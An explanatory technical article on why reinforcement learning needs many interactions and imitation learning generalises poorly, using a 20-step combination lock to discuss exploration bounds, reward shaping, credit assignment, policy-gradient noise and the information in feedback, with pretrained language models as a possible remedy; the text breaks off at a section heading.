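# Why reinforcement learning needs many interactions, why imitation learning fails on unseen situations, and what pretrained language models change

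## Learning by trial and reward, and learning by copying an expert

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two ways to train a computer program to make a series of decisions, such as the moves in a game, the motor commands of a robot arm, or the clicks that book a flight. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In imitation learning, it trains on recordings of an expert, usually a person, and learns to do what the expert did. Reinforcement learning tends to need a very large number of attempts, and imitation learning tends to fail in situations missing from the recordings. Many researchers now start both kinds of training from a large language model, a program already trained on a vast amount of text, hoping that its general knowledge will make up for both weaknesses.

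### States, actions and rewards

Both methods use the same description of the task. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. One action and the resulting reward and state make up one *environment interaction*. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, after which the environment resets, and the *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in an episode. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters.

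Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook that introduces these terms. A robot's own motors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the calculation of the reward, even when the agent knows exactly how it works.

Mathematicians call such a task a *Markov decision process*, and it fits on one line:

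M = (S, A, P, R, d₁, H)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′|s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) the reward for that action, d₁ the distribution of starting states and H the horizon. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything from the past that still matters. A photograph of a chessboard does not meet this requirement, for instance, because it does not show whether the king has already moved and so whether castling is still legal.

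The same scheme covers programs that work on the web. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the contents of a web page or the output of a software tool as the state, and a click, a tool call or written text as the action. The scheme fits less well here because a page rarely shows everything that matters. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) describes the usual remedy of giving the agent its recent observations as well as the latest one, or a running summary of them. This recovers some of the missing information, but often not all.

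### The 20-step lock

A toy task lets us compare methods numerically. An agent goes through 20 steps, each with two levers, A and B, only one of which is correct. The pattern of correct levers is arbitrary but stays the same in every episode. A correct pull moves the agent to the next step. A wrong pull moves it into a dead state, where it stays for the rest of the 20 steps, whatever it pulls. If all 20 pulls are correct, the agent gets a reward of 1 after the last one. Otherwise its total reward is 0.

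In the notation above, S contains the 20 live steps and the dead state, A contains the two levers, P is deterministic, R is zero except for pulling the correct lever at step 20, and H = 20. One episode therefore takes 20 interactions. The agent can tell the states apart but isn't told which one is the dead state.

Researchers call this design the *combination lock*. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to the computer scientists Koenig and Simmons, and Foster and Rakhlin's monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show how badly trying actions at random can do. A recent paper on language models, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), includes a version in which a wrong choice sends the agent back to the first step. The lock is deliberately harsh, whereas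 most real tasks offer some sign of progress along the way. Results on the lock are therefore useful for understanding a mechanism, but they are poor evidence of how hard any particular real task will be.

### Two sources of instruction

A reinforcement learner starts with a policy, often a random one, runs episodes, and raises the probability of actions that led to reward. Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should specify what the designer wants and leave open how to get it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. But the more closely a reward matches the final goal, the later it tends to arrive, and in a task like the lock it can be so rare that the learner has almost nothing to learn from.

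Imitation learning does without the reward. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, describe it as the same framework with the rewards hidden and a set of somebody else's episodes in their place. The data are pairs, D = {(s₁, a₁), …, (s_N, a_N)}, each consisting of a state the expert faced and the action the expert took there. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning on these pairs. It looks for the policy that minimises

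L(π) = −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

This sum is small when the policy gives a high probability to the expert's action in every recorded state. A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. People who train language models call this procedure *supervised fine-tuning*, and Zhang and colleagues report that most current language agents learn this way. The expert is often a person steering the agent by keyboard or joystick, but it can also be a scripted controller or another trained policy.

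Some imitation learners don't work from a fixed set of state-action pairs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses behaviour cloning alongside interactive imitation, where the learner can ask the expert for the correct action during training, and inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner tries to infer the reward the expert was pursuing. Other methods use only the sequence of states the expert passed through, without the expert's actions.

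### What each method gets free, and what it pays for

Demonstrations remove the search for reward because they already show how to reach it, from the first step to the last. In theory the advantage can be very large. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) proves that on one specially built task an imitator learns exponentially faster than any reinforcement learner. In that proof, however, the learner can ask the expert for the long-run value of an action, which is more information than a recording of the expert's behavior provides. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) proves a similar gap using only recordings of the expert's states. On its tasks, also specially built, the number of episodes that any reinforcement learner needs grows exponentially with the horizon. Neither proof establishes the size of the gap in ordinary tasks, which has to be measured by experiment.

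Imitation has other drawbacks. Someone has to produce the demonstrations, and they have to be good because an imitator also copies a weak expert's mistakes, as *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Less obviously, the imitator doesn't learn what happens after a mistake. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to book flights from recordings of only successful bookings. It never sees the error message that follows an invalid date, so it gets no practice in dealing with one. Its policy will also differ slightly from the expert's, so it can reach such states once it acts on its own.

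Interaction supplies this missing information. An agent that enters an invalid date sees the resulting page, which Zhang and colleagues argue is useful training material even without a reward. But learning by interaction is not always practical. Many websites offer no trustworthy reward, since a form can appear to go through without any sign of whether each field was right. Many also lack a simulator or a standard way to return to the starting state, and with a physical robot a bad attempt may break something. Santana lists unsafe trial and error and the difficulty of writing a good reward among the main reasons people choose imitation.

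In practice, the two methods are often combined. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei regards imitation as useful for raising a model's success rate above zero. Once the model can make reasonable attempts, he prefers that it learn only from its own, since its strengths differ from a person's. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it follows from the drawbacks of each method, because demonstrations are most useful while the agent cannot yet earn reward, and its own mistakes are most useful once it is nearly competent.

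### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Claims about efficiency in this field often don't distinguish between environment interactions, expert demonstrations and computation. A method is *sample-efficient* if it needs few interactions to reach a given level of performance, regardless of how many demonstrations or how much computation it uses.

The difference between computation and interaction is clearest when the rules are known. Sutton and Barto remark that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. That person still needs to calculate, and handling a real cube would add no new facts. For tasks with known P and R, the standard calculation is *dynamic programming*, which starts at the last step and works backwards. At each state it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward. Anyone with the lock's wiring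 diagram could run this procedure by comparing two levers at each of 20 steps, without pulling any. Without the diagram, every fact about the lock has to come from pulling levers or from somebody who already knows.

AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, used large amounts of expert data, interaction and computation. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then trained against itself for 60,000 years of game time, more than 3,000 times as much. This was feasible because StarCraft is software, so many copies can run at once and a year of play requires mostly chips and electricity. Live websites and robot arms cannot be run in parallel nearly as much, so interactions are the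 scarce resource there. A low interaction count therefore means little without knowing how much expert data and computation the method used instead.

### The language model and the claim

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable, over a very large number of passages. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes large language models as having billions of parameters and being trained on several terabytes of text. "Pretrained" means trained before the task at hand and independently of it. To use the model as an agent, a program writes the current state as text, often with a list of permitted actions, and has the model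 continue. If the continuation is "click Submit", the program performs the click and adds the new page to the text. The model is then a policy in the sense defined earlier, because the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The action probabilities the model has before it learns anything from the task are its *prior*.

The claim under test is that this pretrained knowledge reduces the number of interactions reinforcement learning needs and widens the range of situations imitation can handle. Luketina and colleagues argued for an early version of this claim in 2019, when reinforcement learning methods took "millions or billions of interactions" and often failed on tasks only slightly different from their training tasks. They pointed out that ordinary text contains facts such as that keys open doors, and an agent that starts with this fact doesn't have to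 discover it by trying every object on every door. Cao and colleagues made the same case for large language models, citing work that uses a model's suggestions to reduce interactions and its feedback to help a policy in unseen environments.

Shunyu Yao's 2025 essay *The Second Half* looks back at OpenAI's attempts to train agents by reinforcement learning before it had strong language models. The company made great progress on the video game Dota and on robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao argues that these agents lacked prior knowledge, which may matter more than either the learning algorithm or the environment. The history is consistent with this view but does not establish the cause, because models, computing power and training methods all changed over the same years.

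The position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* hypothesizes, however, that pretraining on human text helps exploration at first but may then hold the model near familiar ways of reasoning that later reinforcement learning cannot easily escape. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yihang Yao, Guangtao Zeng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning remains sample-inefficient even when it starts from a language model. Some starting models improve after little training, while others need far more data.

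On the lock, the benefit to reinforcement learning depends on the probability the prior gives the correct lever at each step. If the levers have no labels, no text can help with the choice, and the probability is one half. If they have labels such as "open" and "jam", a language model will probably favour the correct lever from the first episode. If those labels are the wrong way round, the pretrained agent starts out worse than chance. Labels also matter for imitation, because a policy cloned from recordings of one lock has no basis for acting on a second lock with a different pattern unless the labels mean the same on both and the policy has learned what they mean.

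## Why finding a reward can take so many attempts

Without helpful labels or recordings to copy, an agent that picks each lever of the lock at random has a 1/2 chance of being right at each step and a 1/2²⁰ chance of being right 20 times in a row. It needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to succeed once, or about 21 million pulls. Until then, every episode ends with a reward of 0, whether the first mistake came at step 1 or step 20.

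Keeping a list of the sequences already tried saves only about half of these interactions. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that working through such a list gives an even chance of success within about H × A^H/2 interactions, where A is the number of actions. For the lock, that is 10.5 million. They also prove that for every algorithm there is some deterministic task on which it does practically no better than the list. On the lock, some algorithms do much better, as long as the agent can recognise where it is.

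### Searching in order

An agent that sees its state can start by pulling lever A at every step. If A is wrong at step 3, the agent enters the dead state and stays there for the rest of the episode. Live states never repeat within an episode, so when a state repeats, the agent can infer that it is the dead state and that the pull that first led there was wrong. In the second episode, it pulls A, A, B, and then A from step 4 on. Each failed episode corrects one step permanently (a mistake at step 20 shows up as a missing reward), so the agent opens the lock by the 21st episode at the latest. Half the first guesses are right on average, so it takes an average of 11 episodes, or 220 pulls.

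The saving requires recognisable states, memory and directed search. An agent that kept perfect notes but pulled levers at random would still succeed only about once in a million episodes. A common method, *ε-greedy*, usually takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally takes a random one. Before the first reward no lever looks better than any other, so ε-greedy does little better than pulling at random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that ε-greedy works tolerably when each episode is a single decision, but on the lock its losses grow exponentially with the horizon.

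An agent can explore in a more directed way through *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, treating an untested action as if it led to a high reward until a test proves otherwise. According to *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this approach is used by almost all algorithms with polynomial guarantees, meaning that the number of attempts grows like a fixed power of the horizon instead of multiplying with every added step. In the position paper *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) tested an optimistic algorithm, UCB-VI, on a 5×5 grid where the agent must find a goal square. It needed a median of 53 episodes, against 1,205 for standard Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Better search explains only part of that gap, because UCB-VI also builds a model of the environment and plans with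 it.

### When no state comes back

The search is harder if the lock shows a new picture at every step and never repeats one. The agent can count its pulls, so it knows when it is at step 7, but it can't tell whether it is still on the correct path or has been in the dead state since step 3. Its notes therefore don't help, and it has to guess whole sequences again. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this variant as a lock with rich observations. Web pages and conversations are close to this case, because a language-model agent's state is usually all the text so far, and two episodes rarely produce the same text.

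In practice, the pictures usually have something in common. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a lock with 100 steps, ten actions and high-dimensional observations, where random actions succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its algorithm, HOMER, learns to group observations that come from the same hidden state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) reports that both HOMER and the newer BRIEE solve the 100-step lock, and that BRIEE needs less data. A learner can therefore handle unfamiliar pictures if it can work out which hidden state produced them. The number of attempts needed becomes exponential when the relation between pictures and hidden states could be anything.

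*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that the number of episodes can still grow exponentially with H when the learner has a list of candidate policies that includes the best one and can start episodes in the middle of the task. On the plain lock, midway starts would solve the problem, because the agent could learn the lever at step 20 first, then the one at step 19, and so on back to the start. Li prevents this by changing the rewards so that the average reward from a midway start is the same unless the agent gets the entire remaining sequence right. The result holds at least for deterministic algorithms that must choose their answer from the list.

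Under the stronger condition that the resets cover wherever any single action might lead, Li gives an algorithm that learns backwards in blocks of √H steps. The number of interactions it needs grows exponentially in √H instead of H, so for a task of 100 steps the exponent is of order 10 instead of 100. Li, who obtained the results with GPT 5.6 Pro, also proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth under this condition.

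### The minimum cost in small environments

The lock is free of noise, so a single pull shows what a lever does. If the right lever merely worked slightly more often than the wrong one, the agent would have to pull both many times. A *minimax lower bound* puts a number on this. It is the number of episodes that any algorithm needs on the hardest task of a given size. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that

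N ≥ (1/3456) · (H³SA/ε²) · ln(1/δ)

Here N is the expected number of episodes, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The final policy's total reward may fall short of the best policy's by at most ε, and δ is the allowed probability of missing that target. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode of H steps is at most H. The dynamics may change from step to step.

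The factors come from the task used in the proof. The agent chooses how long to wait, walks down a branching tree to one of many leaves, and picks an action there. Every combination of moment, leaf and action leads to a rewarding state with probability 1/2, except one, which has a slightly higher probability. There are roughly H × S × A combinations to test, which accounts for S, A and one H. The rewarding state keeps giving reward for a large part of the episode, so an advantage of ε in total reward corresponds to a difference in probability of only about ε/H. Detecting a difference that small between two coins takes about (H/ε)² flips, which accounts for the other two factors of H and the 1/ε².

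For a task about the size of the lock, with 18 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, the bound is about 6,200 episodes when ε = 0.2 (1% of the maximum reward) and δ = 0.05. Halving ε quadruples it. The constant 1/3456 is a by-product of the proof, so the formula is a better guide to how the number of episodes grows than to the actual count. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of such results, confirms the growth rate, giving SAH³/ε² as both necessary and sufficient up to logarithmic factors.

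The factor H³ is less severe than it looks, because it depends partly on how the reward is scaled. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as on the lock, and ε is a fraction of that, two of the three factors of H cancel. If the dynamics are also the same at every step, the third cancels too. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound for that case as SA/ε² and presents an algorithm that matches it, apart from logarithms and an extra term of S⁸A³/ε. For 18 states and 2 actions that extra term is about 88 billion/ε, so the match is of theoretical interest only. Still, the lower bound does not contain H, so length alone does not make a task need more attempts.

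The number of attempts needed can grow with the number of distinct situations, S. When S is very large, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues replace it in their bound with A^(H/3−2), where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in each attempt. This term grows exponentially with H. With four actions and 60 steps, it equals 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion.

### Good features may not help

An agent that treats every state separately ignores the similarities between them. Theorists model similarity with *features*, a list of d numbers that describes each state and action. Steier reports that if rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the number of attempts needed depends on d, not on the number of states. Any good set of features might be enough, including those from a pretrained network.

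*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent with a good representation can still need a very large number of attempts. The task is a tree in which every choice leads to a new state. A tree with 20 levels has 524,288 end states, and only one gives a reward of 1. The agent has a complete map and can start in any state, so it can easily reach the end states, but it still has to check them more or less one by one to find the reward.

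Du and colleagues then give every state a feature vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the others, and prove that linear functions of these features predict the value of every policy to within an error δ (here a prediction error, not the failure probability above). The number of episodes is nevertheless at least of the order of

min{S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)}

With 22,000 features and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the last term is close to a million. Checking one end state changes the predictions for the others by less than the error, so the agent learns almost nothing about them.

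The result describes the worst case and assumes that the features are good but not perfect. Du and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in a deterministic environment, a polynomial number of episodes is enough if the features predict the optimal values exactly. If the features exactly describe only the best policy, the agent can still need exponentially many episodes. But if it can watch an expert, behaviour cloning on those same features needs only polynomially many examples.

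### Why many tasks are easier than the worst case

Popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn many video games, even though they explore more or less at random and, by the arguments so far, should fail on any long task. To find out why, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan listed every state of 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen game benchmark and 33 grid mazes, with horizons from 10 to 200 steps. They could then calculate, for each action, the average reward that follows if the agent takes that action and then acts at random until the end. In about two-thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest such average is optimal. PPO, a widely used algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million interactions in 95 environments, and this strategy is optimal in 80 of them. PPO failed in 24 others where the strategy is also optimal.

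The finding suggests a simple algorithm. From the current step, the agent tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. The total cost is

H² · A^k · m = H² · A^(k + log_A m)

The *effective horizon* is the exponent k + log_A m, with the best choice of k and the smallest m that works. It replaces the full horizon in the worst-case formula.

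On the lock, the effective horizon is about 20. After a correct first pull, random levers open the lock on average once in 2¹⁹ episodes, so the agent needs about half a million attempts to see any difference between the two levers. Suppose the agent instead received, at the end of each episode, one point for every correct pull before its first mistake. A correct first lever would then always earn at least one point, and a wrong one would earn nothing. The agent could find the correct lever at each step by trying each one once, and would need 40 episodes for the whole lock. The reward would still arrive only at the end, so the lack of partial credit, rather than the delay, makes the original lock hard.

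For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ interactions. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million. PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan compared the predictions of several formulas with the number of interactions actually used in the environments that the algorithms solved. They scored each formula by rank correlation, which is 1 when the formula puts the environments in the right order of difficulty.

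| Prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typically off by a factor of, PPO | Typically off by a factor of, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Measured result of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranks the environments by difficulty about as well as PPO's results predict DQN's ranking, or the reverse, though its estimates of the number of interactions needed are rough. Calculating it requires a full list of states, so it mostly explains results after the fact. A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. A similar simple algorithm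 succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those that both failed to solve.

*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) reports weaker results. The researchers trained DQN on variants of four kinds of game and tried to predict its accumulated losses from the effective horizon and two other measures of difficulty. One model for all the games explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models explained about 60% when the agent received a list of numbers describing the state, and about 30% when it received images. The study doesn't overturn the earlier result, because it covers fewer kinds of environment and predicts a different quantity. But it suggests that the effective horizon measures the difficulty of finding reward and leaves out the difficulty of learning to interpret what the agent sees.

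### Paying for progress

A designer can make a task easier by adding rewards for partial progress, which is called *reward shaping*. With a reward of 0.05 for each correct pull, the agent can detect each mistake immediately, and the lock takes at most 21 episodes even if no picture ever repeats.

The drawback is that the agent now maximises the new reward, which may not be what the designer wanted. Suppose a wrong pull sends the agent back to step 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 pulls but ends early if the lock opens. Opening the lock straight away earns 20 × 0.05 + 1 = 2. An agent that makes 19 correct pulls and then deliberately gets the last one wrong earns 0.95 per round, or 47.5 over 50 rounds. The best policy does this 49 times and opens the lock only with the last 20 pulls, for a total of 48.55.

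The standard protection is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state a progress score, adds to the agent's reward when the score rises, and subtracts the same amount when it falls. Going back to step 1 then subtracts the 0.95 gained on the way, so the extra rounds add nothing. But the designer has to know which states are closer to the goal, which is often much of what the agent was supposed to find out. A language model could supply a guess at the scores.

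A progress score that preserves the best policy does not guarantee faster learning. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan trained PPO and DQN on 77 versions of their grid mazes with shaped rewards, and used the effective horizon to predict how much the shaping would change the number of interactions needed to learn. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

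Badly chosen intermediate rewards can also be worse than none. *PC-PG* (2020) tests agents on a pair of locks that give a small penalty for every correct step, nothing for a wrong one, and a large reward at the far end. PPO solved the task when the locks were two steps long but failed at every longer length, because the penalties steered it into dead states, from which it could not reach the reward. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar observations raised its success rate to about half. The paper's own algorithm, which seeks out parts of the environment it has not yet covered, succeeded at every length.

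## Why each attempt teaches so little

An agent that has found some reward still has to work out which of its actions earned it, a problem called *credit assignment*. The most common way of training a neural-network policy handles this crudely, by giving every action in an episode the same credit or blame.

### One number for twenty decisions

The *policy gradient* method runs an episode, adds up the reward, and adjusts the network to make the actions it took more or less likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, calculates the adjustment from one episode as

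ĝ = R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here R is the total reward, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The learner averages ĝ over a batch of episodes, moves the parameters a small step in that direction, and runs new episodes. Over infinitely many episodes, the average is exactly the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, but an estimate from one episode can be far off.

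On the lock, R is 0 until the agent first succeeds, so every update before then is zero. After that, credit is easy to assign, because success means all 20 pulls were right. If one update raises each correct lever's probability from 50% to 60%, the chance of opening the lock rises from about one in a million to about one in 27,000.

An easier version of the lock isolates the credit problem. Suppose a wrong pull has no effect on later steps, and the agent gets one point at the end of the episode for each correct pull. Pulling at random scores 10 on average. The policy has one adjustable number per step, and raising it makes the correct lever more likely. When each lever has a 50% chance of being pulled, ∇ log π for that number is +½ after a correct pull and −½ after a wrong one, and the true gradient of the expected score is +¼.

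If the agent gets the first pull wrong and 12 of the other 19 right, the score is 12, so the estimate for the first step is 12 × (−½) = −6. This has the wrong sign and is 24 times the size of the true gradient, because the wrong pull happened to occur in a good episode. Across episodes, the estimate has a standard deviation of 5.1, about 20 times the true gradient. The agent needs 419 episodes to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the gradient, compared with one episode if the lock had only one step.

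### Subtracting the average

Most of this noise is easy to remove by subtracting a *baseline*, b, from the reward:

ĝ = (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. A constant baseline multiplied by these changes therefore averages out to zero and adds no bias. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) showed that the best constant baseline is close to the long-run average reward. With b = 10, the misleading episode contributes −1 instead of −6, and the number of episodes needed falls from 419 to 19.

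The remaining noise comes from the other 19 pulls, which affect the score but have nothing to do with the first step. A gentle lock with H steps needs H − 1 episodes. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains more generally why noise grows with the horizon. Each step adds an uncorrelated term to the sum in the formula, so the sum's variance grows almost linearly with the number of steps.

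The figures 419 and 19 are values of the same ratio, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared size of the true gradient. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculate this ratio exactly for simple control problems. They find that it usually rises as the policy approaches the best one, sometimes without limit. They also prove that it can grow exponentially with the horizon when the controlled system is unstable, meaning that small disturbances build up. The ratio also rises in the gentle lock as the agent improves. Once the agent pulls the correct lever 99% of the time at every step, it needs 116 episodes instead of 19, because most episodes no longer contain the mistake it has to learn from.

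### Estimating the future instead of waiting for it

A *value function*, V(s), estimates how much reward the agent will collect from state s onwards. With one, the agent can judge an action immediately by how much it changes the outlook:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

*Bootstrapping* means replacing the actual future reward with an estimate of it. On the gentle lock, if the state includes the number of correct pulls so far, the right V is that number plus half the pulls remaining. A correct pull raises V by ½ and a wrong one lowers it by ½. Multiplying this change by ∇ log π, which is also +½ for a correct pull and −½ for a wrong one, gives exactly ¼ at every step of every episode, so the gradient estimate has no noise.

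In practice, the agent has to learn V from the same noisy episodes, and its early estimates are wrong. If V rates the state after a wrong first pull 1.5 points too high, the wrong lever looks half a point better than the correct one, and the average gradient is −⅛ instead of +¼. More episodes don't correct this while V stays wrong. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) calls bias "more pernicious" than variance because extra data reduces variance, but a biased learner can settle on a poor policy however much data it has.

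Their compromise is to add up the later changes in outlook as well, each with less weight than the one before:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the formula relies entirely on V for the future. With λ = 1, it uses the actual rewards and keeps V only as a baseline, so errors in V cause no bias but the noise returns. The *discount factor* γ also shrinks distant rewards, which reduces noise but makes the agent undervalue actions with long-lasting effects, even if V is perfect. Schulman and colleagues used the method to teach simulated two-legged robots to run, which took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time. As they point out, δ is also a potential-based shaped reward with V as the progress score, so an agent that learns V is learning its own partial credit.

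### The same credit for every word

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly skip this refinement. A common method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Every token in an attempt then gets the same signal. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it is an open question whether deeper use of bootstrapping would work better.

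Language model episodes are much longer than the lock's 20 steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports about 500 tokens for a grade-school math answer and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Agents that use tools often produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call on its third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

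Zhang also proves that the written record may not be enough to assign credit, no matter how many episodes the learner has. Suppose the better of two actions depends on something hidden, such as the state of a remote server, and the agent has always picked the action that suited that state and succeeded. Its records can't show which action is better on average. One solution is to restore the environment to the moment of the choice, try the other action, and compare the results. This takes extra interactions and only works if the environment can be restored.

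### Why old attempts lose their value

The formula for ĝ averages over episodes from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the old episodes come from the wrong distribution. The learner can correct for this by weighting each old episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, and over many steps the weights become so uneven that a few episodes dominate the average.

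If an update moves the probability of one of two actions from 50% to 60% at each of 20 steps, 1,000 old episodes are worth about 460 new ones by the usual measure. If the probability moves to 70%, they are worth about 50. Over 200 steps, even the move to 60% makes them worth less than one new episode. Strictly *on-policy* methods avoid this problem by using each batch for one update and then discarding it. Methods that reuse old data need other ways to limit the error.

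When training language models, developers sometimes use a partial correction. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) describes one that weights each token only by its own ratio of new to old probability. This avoids multiplying ratios across tokens, but it doesn't account for the different states the new policy would reach, so it is accurate only when the policy has changed little.

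### Counting bits

Even a learner that assigned credit perfectly could learn only as much as the feedback contains. Information theory measures this in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, when the result is rarely a surprise. For an agent guessing at random on the original lock, it is 0.00002 bits. Knowing the lock means knowing 20 levers, or 20 bits, so at that rate the agent needs about a million episodes, in line with the earlier count of random guesses.

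*LoRA Without Regret* explains why this limit applies to the policy gradient. The gradient estimate is a long vector, ∇ log π, multiplied by one number, the reward minus the baseline. The vector depends only on what the agent did, so all the update's information about which behavior earns reward comes from that number. If a policy never earns any reward, the number never varies and the agent learns nothing.

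The limit is higher when the agent receives more feedback than pass or fail. The table compares the lock with its gentle version for an agent that knows nothing yet.

| What the agent learns from in one episode | Information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, original lock | 0.00002 |
| Where the first mistake happened, original lock | 2 |
| Total score, gentle lock | 3.2 |
| A separate mark for each pull, gentle lock | 20 |
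| One demonstration, either lock | 20 |

The second row explains how the agent could open the lock in 11 episodes on average by noticing when it entered the dead state. It learned from the states it saw, and the reward only confirmed the result at the end. Thinking Machines argues more generally that an algorithm could extract far more information from each episode by learning to predict its observations, so the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients.

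According to the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), a demonstration provides log₂(1/α) bits, where α is the agent's chance of succeeding without it, so demonstrations provide more information when success is rarer. This only helps if someone else supplies the demonstration. An agent needs about 1/α attempts to find its own successful example, so it still gets at most one bit per attempt. The same limit therefore applies to training a model on its own successful attempts.

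Repeated attempts at the same question also give overlapping information. When a question has a single correct answer, *sft v rl* shows that K attempts carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total, or about 4 bits for 16 attempts. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, 16 per question. Thinking Machines counts this as 5.3 million bits, but the tighter limit allows only about 1.4 million, or 170 kilobytes.

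### Are a few bits enough?

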